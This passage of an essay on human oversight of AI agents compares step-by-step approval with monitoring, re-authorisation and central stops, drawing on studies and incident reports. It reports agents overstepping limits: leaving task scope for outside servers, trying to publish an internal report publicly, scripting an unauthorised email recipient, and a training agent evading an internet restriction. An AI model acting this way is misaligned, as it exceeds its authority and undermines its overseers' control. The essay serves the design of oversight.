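harmful actions a day. The second reviewer catches more than three times as many by looking at a fiftieth of the actions.

The second reviewer might do so much better partly because they have more time. In an eight-hour day, they can spend 144 seconds on each action, while the first reviewer can spend only 2.9.

The example assumes that most harmful actions are irreversible, that someone can tell in advance which actions are irreversible, and that the reviewer uses the extra time to check them properly. It also counts every harmful action equally, though the one the second reviewer never sees can be reversed if somebody notices it.

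The second reviewer catches more than the first by spotting anything over 2/9, or about 22 per cent, of the harmful actions in the smaller pile, so the result requires little improvement in attention. The sorting matters more. If it put only 2 of the 10 harmful actions among the 200, the second reviewer would catch 1.6 a day, fewer than the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly compares a safety system that sends a person 5 actions a day with one that sends 500, and concludes that the second can be less safe. Its results also come from modelling, not from observing people.

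One experiment gives some reason for caution. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise an imaginary assistant for a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Seven of them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided on every action. For the second group, an AI model allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10, including all 7 that went too far, to the participants. The third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

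| Group | Requests per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| AI model referred some actions | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

People didn't check requests any better when there were fewer of them. The rules also decided very little, because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of the requests that followed. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already been careful, though the study can't show this.

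The experiment was small, and Yan assigned some of the later participants only to the group that set rules. Eighteen requests are also too few to tire most people; Anthropic's testers did worst after 50. Going beyond the original request isn't always harmful, either. Most participants were happy for the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, and someone who approves $12 of travel insurance has arguably authorised it. The results still suggest that reviewers won't check more carefully just because they have less to check, though they don't refute the illustration.

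### Four alternatives to approving everything

People could replace most step-by-step approvals with one or more of four arrangements. All four let people set the goal, which is most of what the argument from legitimacy requires, but they differ in how well they satisfy the other reasons for human control.

| Arrangement | What people still decide | Reasons it satisfies | Reasons it leaves largely unmet |
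|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for irreversible steps | Whether those steps go ahead | Error, responsibility | Authority, for steps that are reversible but not permitted |
| Fresh authorisation when the task changes | Whether the agent may do something new | Authority, responsibility | Error within the original task |
| Automated monitoring | Which actions the monitor should block | Error, and authority where people have set clear limits | Responsibility, unless a named person answers for the monitor |
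| Central stop | Whether the system keeps running | Uncertainty, part of responsibility | Error and authority, because the step may already have happened |

In the illustration, irreversible steps need approval, but it is hard to choose which steps should. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, an agent may have permission to read a company's salary records and to update its website, but it shouldn't use what it learned from the records to update the website. A reviewer who sees only a request to update the website might approve it, so the request would need to include the source of the new text.

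In *When One Task Becomes Another*, Wendi Soto (2026) addresses a different problem, which is that an agent can keep a legitimate goal but pursue it in ways nobody authorised. Soto argues that the agent should need fresh authorisation from outside whenever its task materially changes. The system around the agent would decide whether to permit the new action, so the decision wouldn't depend on the agent's drive to finish. Under this rule, an agent going from a practice program to Hugging Face's servers would have needed permission first. Several of the agents knew those servers were out of scope and carried on, so leaving the decision to them didn't work.

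In *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, Zava (2026) suggests a related check for when an agent loses its context, the text that tells it what it has been doing and why. The harness would reload the task and its limits before letting the agent use any more tools. Zava cites an OpenAI report from October 2026 about an agent that, after losing its context, began an unrelated task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an email, but never ran them.

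The weakness of Soto's proposal is that somebody has to define what counts as a material change. An agent could move far from its task in small steps without needing approval if the definition is too narrow, and people will get so many requests that they start approving them by habit again if it is too broad. As with any approval, the person who gives it may also lack the authority to do so.

Automated monitoring avoids fatigue, and it can stop an action before it takes effect. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user for a decision. But monitors miss things. Anthropic found that an earlier version of its check let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went further than users wanted. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes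 to important systems themselves.

A central stop lets people halt all of an agent's work without approving each step. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the system does this by refusing the job's next request to the model. This works because a model produces nothing unless something calls it. If the system breaks down or someone tampers with it, it refuses all the requests it covers until it is working again. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's public services have separate controls.

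Thirty-five seconds is fast for a person but not for a large group of agents. If 700 agents each took an action every five seconds, they could take 4,900 more actions before the stop took full effect. Stopping the model also doesn't reverse what it has already done.

Deciding to stop an AI system can take much longer than stopping it. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically, but it continued for roughly two and a half hours after the alert, until staff shut it down manually. Control Room, which OpenAI announced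 in November, should make the shutdown itself much faster, but only if a person or a monitor recognises the problem and gives the order.

American lawmakers have proposed requiring some form of emergency stop. Stan reports that experts doubt this would be enough, because large models run in data centres around the world that are designed to keep working when one part fails, and a company may not control all of them.
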